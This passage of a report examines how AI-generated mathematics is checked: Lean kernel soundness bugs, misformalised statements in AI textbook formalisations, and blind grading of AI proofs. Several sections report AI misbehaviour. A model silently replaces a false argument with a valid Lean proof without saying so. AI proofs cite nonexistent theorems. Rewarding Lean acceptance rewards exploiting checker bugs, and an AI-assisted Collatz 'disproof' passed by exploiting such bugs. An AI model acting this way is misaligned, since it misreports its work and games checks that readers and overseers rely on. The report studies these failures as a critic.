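theorem reciprocal : ∃ x : ℝ, 1 / x = 0 := ⟨0, div_zero 1⟩
```

In words, there is a real number x such that 1/x = 0. In ordinary mathematics this is false, but Lean accepts it. Checking it takes four ingredients:

1. **Definitions.** The symbols ℝ and / refer to definitions in Mathlib, the community library that most Lean projects build on. Mathlib defines division for every pair of real numbers. Where ordinary division makes no sense, it sets the answer to 0, so 1/0 = 0.
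2. **The formal statement.** This is the part between the first colon and the sign ":=". In Lean a statement also fixes what counts as a proof of it. A proof that some x has a property must be a pair, consisting of a number and a proof that this number has the property.
3. **The proof term.** This is the part after ":=". Here it is the number 0 paired with "div_zero 1", a library theorem that a/0 = 0 for every a, applied to a = 1.
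4. **The kernel.** The kernel works out what the term proves and compares it with the statement. "div_zero 1" proves that 1/0 = 0, which is the property that x needs when x is 0, so the kernel accepts the theorem.

Most proof terms are far too long to write by hand, so authors write short commands called tactics, which Lean uses to build the term. The software that does this is large and has bugs, as one contributor explains in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a forum thread that Rute (2025) started. The kernel should catch the resulting errors, because it checks the finished term however Lean built it.

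Setting 1/0 to 0 doesn't make Lean contradictory. It lets authors write x/y without first proving that y isn't zero, and theorems that require y to be nonzero, such as (x/y) × y = x, still include that condition. But anyone who wants the example to have its ordinary meaning has to state that some *nonzero* x satisfies 1/x = 0, and no proof of that exists.

### Files that compile without proving the claim

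A file written lazily or dishonestly can compile too. The simplest trick is to leave in the placeholder "sorry", which makes Lean accept a step without proof. Lean normally prints a warning, but in 2025 a user noticed that some of the proofs in a paper on the model DeepSeek-Prover V2 relied on a bug in an old version of Lean, which sometimes inserted the placeholder without a warning.

A file can also declare a new axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof, and derive the theorem from it. An author may have a good reason to do this, such as relying on a published result that would take too long to formalise, but Rute thinks that every added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust. One Lean command lists every axiom a theorem depends on. The list also includes placeholders, so anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms needs an explanation.

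An impossible hypothesis is harder to notice. Lean will accept a proof that every prime number divisible by 4 is larger than itself, because no prime is divisible by 4. In a research theorem with ten technical conditions, two may conflict without anyone noticing. A reader can guard against this by asking for an example that meets all the conditions, preferably with a Lean proof that it does.

Independent checkers, such as nanoda and lean4lean, recheck the finished proof terms with separately written software. Another tool, Comparator, takes a trusted file containing only the statement and tests whether the submitted file proves that statement from the permitted axioms, so someone trustworthy must write the statement first.

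| Flaw | What catches it |
|---|---|
| A placeholder or an extra axiom | The list of axioms |
| A theorem that never went through the kernel | Running the kernel again, or an independent checker |
| A definition that the file has secretly changed | Comparator, if there is a trusted statement, or reading the definitions |
| A definition that means something unexpected, such as 1/0 = 0 | Reading the definitions |
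| Hypotheses that can't all hold | Reading them and looking for an example |

In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny tested seven tiny Lean files, all of which compile. One is a valid proof that 2 + 2 = 4. Five others appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and the last appears to prove that 1 is prime. Listing the axioms exposed two of the six fake proofs, and rerunning the kernel exposed a third. The other three passed every automatic check, including the checker nanoda, and only someone who read the definitions would notice the problem.

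### Bugs in the checkers

The kernel sometimes has a soundness bug, which lets it accept a false theorem. One such theorem is enough to prove anything, because every statement follows from a contradiction.

Lean's developers fixed two soundness bugs in July 2026. Patrick Hulin found the first with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean's release notes (2026), the bug did not affect comparator, and exploiting it required a malicious program inside the Lean file, running alongside the kernel.

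The second case was more serious. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, with no placeholders in it. The file hid a mistake in a part of a certain kind of definition that the kernel had failed to check. According to the notes for the next release, this worked even with comparator. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it, and the developers had a fix within an hour.

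Nanoda didn't have this bug, but it had an unrelated one that its author had fixed only a week earlier. The Collatz file got past the older version by exploiting both. According to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because this part of its design was copied from there, so two checkers are much better than one only if they were written independently.

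Software around the kernel can mislead people too. In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, a nonsensical file that Lean displayed with reassuring blue ticks. The file exploited a bug in a function that cuts up text. The company found the bug while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review.

Models are evidently good at finding such holes, and training that rewards a model whenever Lean accepts its file also rewards it for exploiting them. But these bugs are easy to fix once somebody reports them, and a checker can then rerun the old file on the fixed version. Nobody has shown that a major result of 2026 depends on one. Another contributor to Rute's thread says that when nobody is trying to cheat, the biggest problem is misformalisation, in which a formal statement doesn't mean what its author thinks.

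### The audit of three textbooks

Misformalisation is common when models translate whole books. In *Formalizing Numerical Analysis*, Meek, Ge and colleagues (2026) had AI agents formalise a textbook on numerical methods for differential equations, a subject that Mathlib hardly covers. The agents produced finished Lean versions of 84 of the book's 175 statements and unfinished versions of 12 more.

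Meek and colleagues then audited this project, which they call OpenMath, along with two that other groups had released. RepoProver had formalised a graduate textbook on algebraic combinatorics, and M2F had formalised hundreds of pages of analysis. A language model checked whether each Lean statement implied the original, and whether the original implied the Lean statement. If both were true, the Lean statement counted as faithful. If only the first was true, it was stronger than the original, which is fine. If the Lean statement didn't imply the original, the model marked it "different".

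In a second test, one model translated the Lean statement back into English without seeing the textbook, and a model from another family compared that translation with the original.

| | OpenMath | M2F | RepoProver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 54% | 73% | 82% |
| Stronger | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| Different | 42% | 25% | 18% |
| Different, in the translation test | 40% | 26% | 19% |
| How often the two tests agreed | 73% | 75% | 78% |

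OpenMath had no placeholders and no added axioms, so by the usual measures it was flawless.

Most of the differences that people examined made the Lean version weaker. Most often, the agents had formalised only part of a statement. For example, one textbook definition introduces three quantities, but its Lean version has only one. Other Lean theorems had extra hypotheses. In the most striking example, the original theorem covered n × n matrices for every n, but the agents had proved only seven separate theorems, for n = 1 to 7.

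Two of the researchers regraded 20 OpenMath verdicts. They agreed with all ten that the judge had passed but with only eight of the ten it had marked "different". In both disagreements, the judge had misinterpreted a standard Mathlib way of writing definitions. If the same share of all OpenMath's "different" verdicts were wrong, the true figure for OpenMath would be about 34%, though ten cases are too few to be confident of this.

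The figures for M2F are the least informative. For all but 30 of its 1,864 entries, the "original" was M2F's own description of what it had formalised, so the test mostly measured whether M2F was consistent with itself. The audit could also miss faulty definitions, because the judge saw each Lean statement without the definitions behind it. A theorem that looked faithful but was about a wrongly defined object would pass.

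A "different" theorem is still a correct theorem. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6, which is weaker than current models, and an author is likely to take more care over one main theorem than over each of the many lemmas in a textbook. The audit is most useful for showing that a project can compile without errors even when a substantial share of its statements are not the ones it was supposed to prove. Counting placeholders and axioms can't detect this problem.

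### Errors that a proof exposes and errors that it hides

Some of the research papers that models now produce have the same problem. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard looked at the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena. Of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, he found that around 38 had code that doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise. (The three manuscripts it withdrew over a sign error had no Lean code.)

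Whether a wrong statement gets caught depends on whether it is too strong or too weak. Fermat's last theorem with zero allowed is too strong. It is false, so anyone trying to prove it will fail and find out why. A statement that is too weak is still true, and its proof compiles without errors. For a theorem about all objects of some kind, the dangerous mistakes are therefore leaving cases out and adding hypotheses, as in the audit. For a counterexample, the dangerous mistake is a definition that allows too many objects, such as x = 0 in 1/x, because one of the extra objects may be wrongly accepted as the counterexample.

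This matters most when the statement is long. Because Mathlib is still incomplete, a file often has to supply its own definitions. Buzzard mentions a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of new code, even without a proof. The company Axiom announced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully.

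He considers the proof itself by far the best evidence that the statement is right. This makes sense if the mistake is a wrong definition of one of the exceptional groups in the list, because the real group would then be missing and the theorem would normally be false. But a definition so loose that it covered many groups at once would make the theorem easier to prove, so a proof would not rule out that mistake.

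Claims about algorithms have a further complication, since the formal statement has to define a computer and count its steps. On 26 October OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns a puzzle with n on-off switches and a list of conditions, each involving three switches, and says roughly that no algorithm can do much better than trying all 2ⁿ settings. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) compares the Lean code with the papers. Both papers claim a running time of

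2^O(n log log n / √log n)

but OpenAI's Lean code proves only

2^O(n (log log n)² / √log n)

which is slightly slower. It would still refute the hypothesis, so the mismatch doesn't affect the headline. Both companies' Lean proofs also counted steps on a theoretical machine, while their papers referred to something closer to an ordinary computer. Carlos Toledo, an outsider who used Claude to write his tools, reported closing that gap in November. Another volunteer, Totó Busnello, read both formal statements but did not compare them with the papers. A month after the announcement, according to Novaknown, nobody had confirmed either proof.

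### Four papers on lattices

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattices, written with an internal version of Claude. One describes a new way for a quantum computer to attack ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The other three support the security of such schemes. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that a panel of cryptographers who saw the papers early estimated that the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, even against the lowest security levels of ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

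It is therefore a paper attack, and the evidence for it has to be a proof. Anthropic published Lean versions of the proofs alongside the papers, and Lean confirmed that these proofs establish the formal statements. But Anthropic says that only AI models have compared those statements with the papers, and no independent mathematician had checked the proofs when Martin wrote on 1 December.

Anthropic's repository includes a document listing where the Lean version departs from the papers. Richard De Millo, the first author of the 1979 paper on proof as a social process, links to it in *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), on his blog Number 10. He cites it to support the point that formal correctness doesn't establish that the code matches every published claim. Such a list gives a human reader somewhere to start, but it can contain only the differences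 that a person or a model has found.

If the formal theorem about the attack were weaker than the printed one, the threat would be smaller than the paper implies. If a theorem supporting lattice security had the same flaw, people would have less reason for confidence than they thought. The models that compared the formal and printed statements may also overlook the same errors as the models that wrote them, which is why the audit of textbooks used two model families.

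How much this matters depends on how people use the papers. Nobody has to replace ML-KEM because of an attack that takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, and checking the attack in Lean doesn't help predict whether someone will find a version that takes far fewer. Researchers who want to build on the attack need to know exactly what Claude proved. They can start by reading the formal statements and the definitions they rely on, and let the kernel check the proofs.

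### How people checked two famous results

OpenAI's proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down took a further 17 hours to formalise and verify with GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*. Quanta Magazine reports that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

The Lean proof gives less support to the paper that OpenAI published with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) begin *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* with a small example. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of this, based on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the polynomial is 1 and the product is −1. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the model replaced it, without saying so, with a valid proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x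 + 1), and Lean accepted it. Someone who saw only that the theorem had been "verified in Lean" might have trusted the false proof.

This happens because a model typically revises its Lean code until the kernel accepts it, and the kernel checks only the code, not the written argument. If the written argument is wrong, the model can produce code that the kernel accepts only by departing from that argument.

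Bastounis and colleagues found two places where the Lean code for the Navier–Stokes proof departs from the written version. In the first, the written proof controls the first m derivatives of a certain function by using m + 4 derivatives of another, whereas the Lean code needs m + 5 and so proves a weaker result. In the second, the Lean code proves a different bound on a pressure term by a different method. GPT-6 Astra took about three minutes to point out each mismatch, but confirming them by hand was slow and delicate.

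Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct. The mismatches don't affect whether the theorem is true, but they matter to anyone who wants to use the lemma about derivatives in another paper, because the Lean code supports only the version with m + 5. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that translating mathematics faithfully is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't imply that any particular paper is hard to compare with its code.

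The counterexample to the invariant subspace problem, which Anthropic published on 2 December, was easier to check. The problem concerns Hilbert spaces, which have lengths and angles like ordinary space but may have infinitely many dimensions. It asks whether every bounded linear operator on a Hilbert space maps some closed subspace, other than the zero point and the whole space, into itself. Claude built an operator that maps no such subspace into itself. Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument, and the mathematician Cătălin Badea has published a walk-through of the construction.

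*GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes how a small independent site rebuilt the Lean code, which has only 3,753 lines, from the source files. Three checkers accepted the proof, which uses only the standard axioms. The auditors also rewrote the statement using only Mathlib's definitions, to check that it was about Hilbert spaces. Mathematicians had already found counterexamples in a wider class of spaces in the 1980s, so if the statement had been about that class, the proof would have established a known result instead of a major new one.

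The auditors also tested the word "closed". Without it, the answer to the question is easily shown to be yes. The finite combinations of any nonzero vector and its images under repeated application of the operator form a subspace that the operator maps into itself, and this subspace is too small to be the whole space. So the theorem should fail without "closed", and when they deleted the word, Lean rejected the proof. This sort of test takes little effort and shows that a condition in the statement has its intended effect.

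The result also contradicts two preprints from 2023 that claim to prove the opposite. Unless there is a fault in Lean or in Mathlib's definitions, readers can know that the preprints are wrong without finding the mistakes in them.

### What formalising costs

Until recently, only a few theorems justified the effort of formalising them. The best-known case is the Kepler conjecture, the claim that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramids grocers use to stack oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, with some 250 pages of text and about three gigabytes of computer programs and data. Twelve referees worked on it for about four years and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but couldn't check all the computer calculations.

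Hales wanted more certainty than that. In 2003 he started a project to formalise the whole proof, which he expected to take about 20 years of work. He and a large team finished it in 2014, using the proof assistants HOL Light and Isabelle.

Formalising Fermat's last theorem was also expected to take years, and Buzzard had been leading a community project to do it since 2024. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude did it in 11 days, with only occasional instructions from a person. The proof has 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib, and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems.

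The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. The agents succeeded after switching to Prove2Me, a platform that maps how theorems depend on one another and stores statements separately from proofs. Comparator confirmed that the final statement is the same as Mathlib's.

Anthropic doesn't give a price, but says the agents produced about six billion tokens, the fragments of text that models generate. At an illustrative $25 per million tokens, that output would cost $150,000, not counting the text the agents read. Twenty years of skilled work at $100,000 a year would cost $2 million. The theorems are too different to compare closely, but the agents took far less calendar time.

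| Project | Lines | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kepler conjecture | Not compared here, because it used other languages | 11 years | About 20 years of work, by Hales's early estimate |
| Fermat's last theorem | 13 million | 11 days | Six billion output tokens |
| Navier–Stokes | About 230,000 | 17 hours | Not published |
| Vinogradov's three primes theorem | Not given | Three days | Three personal subscriptions to Claude |

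A reader's comment under the blog post *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) puts the cost of OpenAI's formalisation at $1 million or $2 million, which seems high. At the rate assumed above, formalising Fermat's last theorem cost about a cent a line, and at that price OpenAI's 230,000 lines would cost less than $3,000. OpenAI's model may have been much more expensive and may have discarded much of what it wrote, but together these would have to raise the cost several hundredfold. Perhaps the comment includes the cost of finding the proof.

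Checking such a large file also takes computing resources. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory when he tried to compile the proof of Fermat's last theorem, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He had isolated the code from the rest of his system, because a Lean file can contain programs, and a malicious one could delete the files of whoever checks it.

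### Does cheap formalisation remove the bottleneck?

Buzzard told Anthropic that automatic formalisation will reduce referees' work and make it possible to check mathematics from language models rigorously, a task he described as "typically an extremely costly human-led process". Some mathematicians already use it this way. According to an account reposted on the link blog skybrian-links, one of them received a 12-page AI-generated counterexample in July and refused to read it until it was in Lean. Four hours later he had a 1,076-line file.

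The arithmetic supports Buzzard. In the earlier example, where 5% of claims were true, each confirmed result took 400 hours of an expert's time. If authors had to supply a Lean proof, most false claims would never arrive, because nobody could produce a proof of them. If an expert then needed two hours to compare each formal statement with its paper, each confirmed result would take only three hours, even if a third of the files proved something weaker than the paper claimed.

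The usual reply is that the work moves to checking the statement. Another comment on the same post argues that verification shows whether people proved what they wrote down, but not whether they wrote down the right thing. The commenter grants that when proofs take little effort, it is also easier to revise a statement and try again. The expert's two hours are for a short statement. Somebody who can read 100 lines of definitions an hour would need 56 hours for the 5,600 lines behind the classification of finite simple groups. That is still a short time for a theorem whose original proof fills thousands of pages, but far too long for checking a ten-page paper.

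How much people must still check depends on how long the statement is compared with the proof. For famous problems, machine checking has largely removed the bottleneck in establishing correctness. Fermat's last theorem takes one line to state, and by 2025 Lean users already considered Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis well scrutinised. According to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026), Claude's proof of that hypothesis has 17.4 million lines, which six checkers accept and no person has read. The statement of an ordinary lemma in a preprint is much harder to check. Timothy Chow, a contributor to Rute's thread, points out that an average referee would find it very hard to tell whether the Lean version is the same theorem.

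Once specialists have checked a definition and added it to Mathlib, everybody can use it, and people may have to read only ten lines instead of thousands to check the next statement in that field. Joseph Myers, another contributor, adds that a definition needs supporting theorems before people can be confident that it means what they intended. For example, a file that defines a new kind of group should also include proofs that the standard examples qualify.

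Models can also do some of the comparison, and they don't all have to come from the company that wrote the proof. The two tests in the textbook audit agreed on about three quarters of the statements. If people read only the statements on which the tests disagreed, they would save most of the work but miss any mistake that both tests had made.

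## Controlled tests of AI provers and AI reviewers

A list of announced successes can't show how often AI proofs are right, because it leaves out the failures. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, cite a 2026 lecture in which Tao complained that most of the evidence had "not been gathered under controlled scientific conditions". A controlled test of informal proofs requires people to grade every answer.

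### First Proof

In February 2026 eleven mathematicians published *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), a set of ten questions from their own unpublished research. Most were lemmas from larger works, and each had a human proof of about five pages or less. The mathematicians posted the answers in encrypted form and gave everyone about a week to try the questions.

OpenAI attempted all ten problems and says in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that at least five of its attempts have a high chance of being correct. It also initially thought its answer to problem 2 was probably right, but changed its mind after reading the official commentary and other people's analysis. By an informal count, the entrants together solved about eight of the ten problems at least partly.

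The count is informal because the organisers didn't grade the answers. Mathematicians discussed them on a message board, and according to the Harvard Department of Mathematics, some answers were nearly impossible to vet. It was also hard to tell how much people had helped produce them. OpenAI's staff, for example, sometimes suggested strategies to the model and picked the best of several attempts.

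The organisers did comment on their own tests, in which they gave the questions to GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think using two different prompts. The best answer was correct for two of the ten questions. Many of the other answers solved an easier problem than the one asked. For example, Problem 2 asks for a single function that works for every member of a family, but some answers constructed a different function for each member, which mathematicians already knew how to do.

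Other errors took longer to find. Problem 8 is about smoothing a surface made of flat faces. Abouzaid could see at once that one AI proof had to contain a gap, because it put the surface into a standard position near each corner and each edge without showing that these choices were compatible. He still had to read carefully to find the false step, a claim that one can choose neighbourhoods of the edges and corners that don't overlap. (They must overlap, since every edge ends at a corner.)

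A later project, *RMA* (2026), assigned at least three experts to each first-round problem and hid which system had written each solution. The experts could answer "inconclusive" when they couldn't establish whether a specialised claim was correct.

### The second round

Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe a stricter test in June. The organisers ran every system themselves, using only publicly available models. Each system had 24 hours and one attempt at ten new problems, with no human help. Thirty referees graded the 39 submissions without knowing which system had written them, and at least two referees read each submission.

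The referees met at Harvard for two days. If each worked eight hours a day, they spent 480 hours in total, or about 12 hours per submission. Conditions for checking were favourable, because the submissions were at most 12 pages long and the problems' authors already had proofs.

| System | Main model | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
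| ProofCouncil | GPT-5.5 Pro | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot | GPT-5.5 Pro | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | GPT-5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

(ProofCouncil has only nine verdicts because a technical fault stopped it from answering problem 6. Momus's developers also reported faults that had corrupted parts of its run.)

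The organisers counted the first two verdicts as passes. For a proof with an error or gap, "minor revisions" meant the referee was sure that a specialist could repair it and that nobody would need to check the repair. Of the 39 submissions, 17 (44%) passed. Together the four systems solved seven of the ten problems, but no single system solved more than six.

Referees repeatedly found that the AI systems had written out the routine steps in great detail and skipped the hardest one. For problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem from an earlier paper that would have proved the result immediately, but the paper contains no such theorem. For problem 5, it cited a result as true everywhere, when the result is only true almost everywhere, which allows a negligible set of exceptions. The whole difficulty of the problem lay in those exceptions. One referee explained the error in a sentence, but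 the organisers note that a non-expert would have had trouble isolating it.

A gap in a proof can also lead referees to do research of their own. For problem 8, ProofCouncil presented a crucial step as a known fact, but one of its two citations covered only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the step was probably true and spent a lot of time looking for a proof. They found some ideas and debated whether to ask for major revisions, but the submission was eventually rejected.

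At least four of the 19 rejected submissions took the referees less effort to judge because each included an explicit statement that it was incomplete.

### The third round

The organisers tried to encourage this in October by giving wrong answers negative scores. The scale ran from −1 to 1, a blank answer scored 0, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as correct. First Proof (2026) reports that 30 reviewers again met for two days. The scores below come from *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), whose own system later attempted the same problems. The information about the models comes from First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026).

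| System | Main model | Correct, out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra, with models from Anthropic and Google | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download | 0 |

Siege left five of the ten problems blank, which saved the reviewers from reading five more proofs. But three of the five proofs it submitted were correct (60%), compared with 70% of GPT-6 Astra's. With so few problems, this difference could easily be chance.

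Writing the proofs has become very cheap. GPT-6 Astra's ten answers cost $36, or $3.60 each. There were at most 45 submissions, so if the reviewers again worked 480 hours, they spent an average of at least 10 hours and 40 minutes on each. At the illustrative $150 an hour used earlier for the attack on AES, checking one proof would cost about $1,600, more than 400 times the cost of writing it with GPT-6 Astra.

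The success rate determines how much of that checking is wasted. Dividing the hours per check by the share of correct claims, as in the earlier model of an expert's time, gives about 12 hours of checking per confirmed result for ProofCouncil and 15 for GPT-6 Astra. Reviewers confirmed no results from Humanize's proofs.

These rates apply to problems that people had already solved with a short proof. Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models on 68 open problems posed by Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%), and the other models solved none. Every answer had to be a Lean proof of a statement fixed in advance, so nobody had to read the failed attempts. If the models had submitted informal proofs instead, experts could have had to read dozens of wrong ones for every correct one.

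### Asking for a proof of something false

Many people who use a model to prove a conjecture don't know whether the conjecture is true. BrokenMath, a benchmark from 2025, asked models to prove statements from competition problems that had been altered to make them false. The best model, GPT-5, accepted the false statement as true 29% of the time. GPT-5 is long out of date, so this figure is only of historical interest.

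The second round of First Proof provides newer but indirect evidence. Four of its problems were yes-or-no questions, so each system had to decide which answer to prove. Only two of the 16 submissions argued for the wrong answer, and both came from Momus. The most encouraging case is problem 7, which asks whether a certain space can always be shrunk to a point. All four systems found a counterexample. The mathematicians who posed the problem had spent two or three hours trying to prove a related property before they looked for a counterexample, which they found immediately.

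An open question puts less pressure on a model than an instruction to prove something. The prompt OpenAI supplied for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro included the words "do not return until a complete proof is achieved". Nobody has tested whether this instruction led the model to invent the theorem it quoted for problem 4, but the prompt gave it no acceptable way to report failure. Someone who wants fewer false proofs could ask the model to prove or disprove the statement and say that a partial answer is welcome.

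A model that proves something true may still overstate what it has proved. *OpenProblemBench* (2026), a test on open problems in theoretical science, lists typical cases in which models treated a conditional result as unconditional, extended a finite check to an infinite family, or left an exceptional case out of a classification. A reviewer can catch many of these errors by comparing the theorem with the last line of the proof, without checking the earlier steps.

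### Can models grade proofs?

Because human grading is expensive, researchers have tested whether models can do it by comparing their verdicts with people's on the same proofs. Among the main collections of graded proofs, *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains AI-written proofs that people marked as correct or incorrect, and *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) introduced IMO-GradingBench, named after the International Mathematical Olympiad. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) covers university mathematics. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduced Trojan-Bench, made by planting errors in correct proofs.

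| Collection | Proofs | People's grades | Models' grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Proof Corpus | 5,062, mostly for school-level competition problems | 13 judges; two judges gave the same verdict 90.4% of the time | GPT-5 matched the human verdict 90.8% of the time |
| IMO-GradingBench | 1,000, for olympiad problems | Experts' marks from 0 to 7, sorted into four categories | The best model, o3, chose the right category 54.0% of the time |
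| QEDBENCH | More than 1,300, for university problems | 48 experts, who spent over 1,000 hours and passed 67.7% | Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2% |
| Trojan-Bench | 48, for olympiad problems | Two experts; same mark out of 7 on 58%, within one point on 85% | None of 20 models agreed with the experts as well as they agreed with each other |

The results for GPT-5, o3 and Llama 4 Maverick are also out of date, and current models would probably do better. But the collections are still useful for understanding what a score means.

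Human grades contain mistakes too. Dekoninck and colleagues had two judges grade about a tenth of their proofs, and the judges agreed on 90.4% of those. If each judge is wrong with probability p, independently of the other, they agree with probability (1 − p)² + p², which gives p of about 5%. However, most of the disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error, so the mistakes were probably concentrated among the bad proofs, which made up about 57% of the total. If all the disagreements were about bad proofs, and each judge missed a share q of them, then 0.57 × 2q(1 − q) = 0.096, which gives q of about 9%. An experienced human judge may therefore accept roughly one bad proof in eleven, even at competition level.

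Someone using an AI grader to screen research claims would need to know how often it accepts bad proofs and how often it rejects good ones, which a single accuracy figure doesn't show. GPT-5 gave the wrong verdict on 9.2% of proofs. If its test had the same mix of good and bad proofs as the whole corpus, the model could have accepted up to 16% of the bad ones or rejected up to 21% of the good ones.

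In QEDBENCH, human graders failed 32.3% of the proofs. Llama 4 Maverick's pass rate was 22.5 percentage points higher than theirs, so even if it passed every proof they passed, it must also have passed at least about 70% of the ones they failed (22.5 out of 32.3). Claude Opus 4.5 was also too generous, by an average of 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The paper that reports the low score on IMO-GradingBench also presents an automatic grader whose average scores for 14 models correlated at 0.93 or more with the averages from human experts. The two results are compatible because an average can be right when the individual grades are wrong. A grader that gives ten proofs too many marks and ten others too few can still rank the models correctly. This grader also had a reference solution and marking guidelines, which nobody has for a new theorem. *Escaping the Cognitive Well*, which used automatic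 grading for most of its scores, warns that the grades can be less accurate for AI-written proofs.

Trojan-Bench (October 2026) is more recent, and its design has the advantage that the location of each error is known. The two experts still gave different marks to 42% of the proofs, usually by one point. On graduate-level graph theory, *GTBench* (2026) found more disagreement among experts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, one pair of experts scored 0.77 on one set of answers but 0.48 on another. A model's agreement with two of the experts ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, so it disagreed with the experts about as much as they disagreed with each other.

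Much of this disagreement is about partial credit, which matters less outside examinations. A mathematician who wants to use a theorem needs to know whether the proof works and, if it doesn't, where it fails.

### Finding errors in research

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* tests this more directly, using 100 mathematics papers whose authors later announced a correction. The papers contained 109 known errors. The researchers gave GPT-5.4 mini the original versions and asked it to find the errors. Even after eight runs on each paper, the model missed about 40% of the known errors. It also reported several other errors per paper, which may include some real mistakes that the authors never noticed or announced.

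A second test used 16 submissions from First Proof's second round, whose referee reports describe 24 separate errors. The reviewer was GPT-5.5, a stronger model, and it had to explain what was wrong as well as where.

| Method | Share of the errors found in one run | Share of reports that matched a real error |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the whole proof | 54% | 76% |
| Splitting the proof into parts | 66% | 77% |

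In the second method, the model first rewrites the proof as a series of short pieces, each with its own assumptions and conclusion, then checks each piece separately. One olympiad proof shows why this helps. The proof first shows, as a lemma, that a set S can't contain both a number and its negative. A later step uses the lemma as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in S have the same sign, which is false for {1, −2}. A reader who remembers the lemma only vaguely may miss the change, but it is easy to see when the two statements are side by side.

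The result is impressive, but the sample favours clear cases. The researchers left out one of the four systems because its proofs had too many errors, and kept only submissions on which the referees agreed. Three of the 16 proofs were correct, too few to estimate how often the AI reviewer would reject a correct proof.

The best-known success of an AI reviewer leaves the same question open. A SNARG is a short message that convinces anyone that a claim is true and is much quicker to check than an ordinary witness. The preprint "SNARGs for NP from LWE" claimed to build one for every problem in NP, assuming only that the learning with errors (LWE) problem is hard. Cryptographers had wanted such a construction for years. Google researchers had Gemini review the preprint, then repeatedly criticise its own objections and revise the review. Gemini found that a definition required a property to hold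 always, while the construction guaranteed it only with high probability. This mismatch invalidated the proof, and specialists confirmed the error.

The researchers needed the rounds of self-criticism because a model's first list of objections mixes real errors with invented ones and trivial complaints. The case shows that the loop can find an important error. But without a false-positive rate, nobody can tell how many sound papers it would wrongly flag, or how many hours specialists would spend dismissing its objections. Measuring that rate would require running the loop on a set of papers that includes many correct ones.

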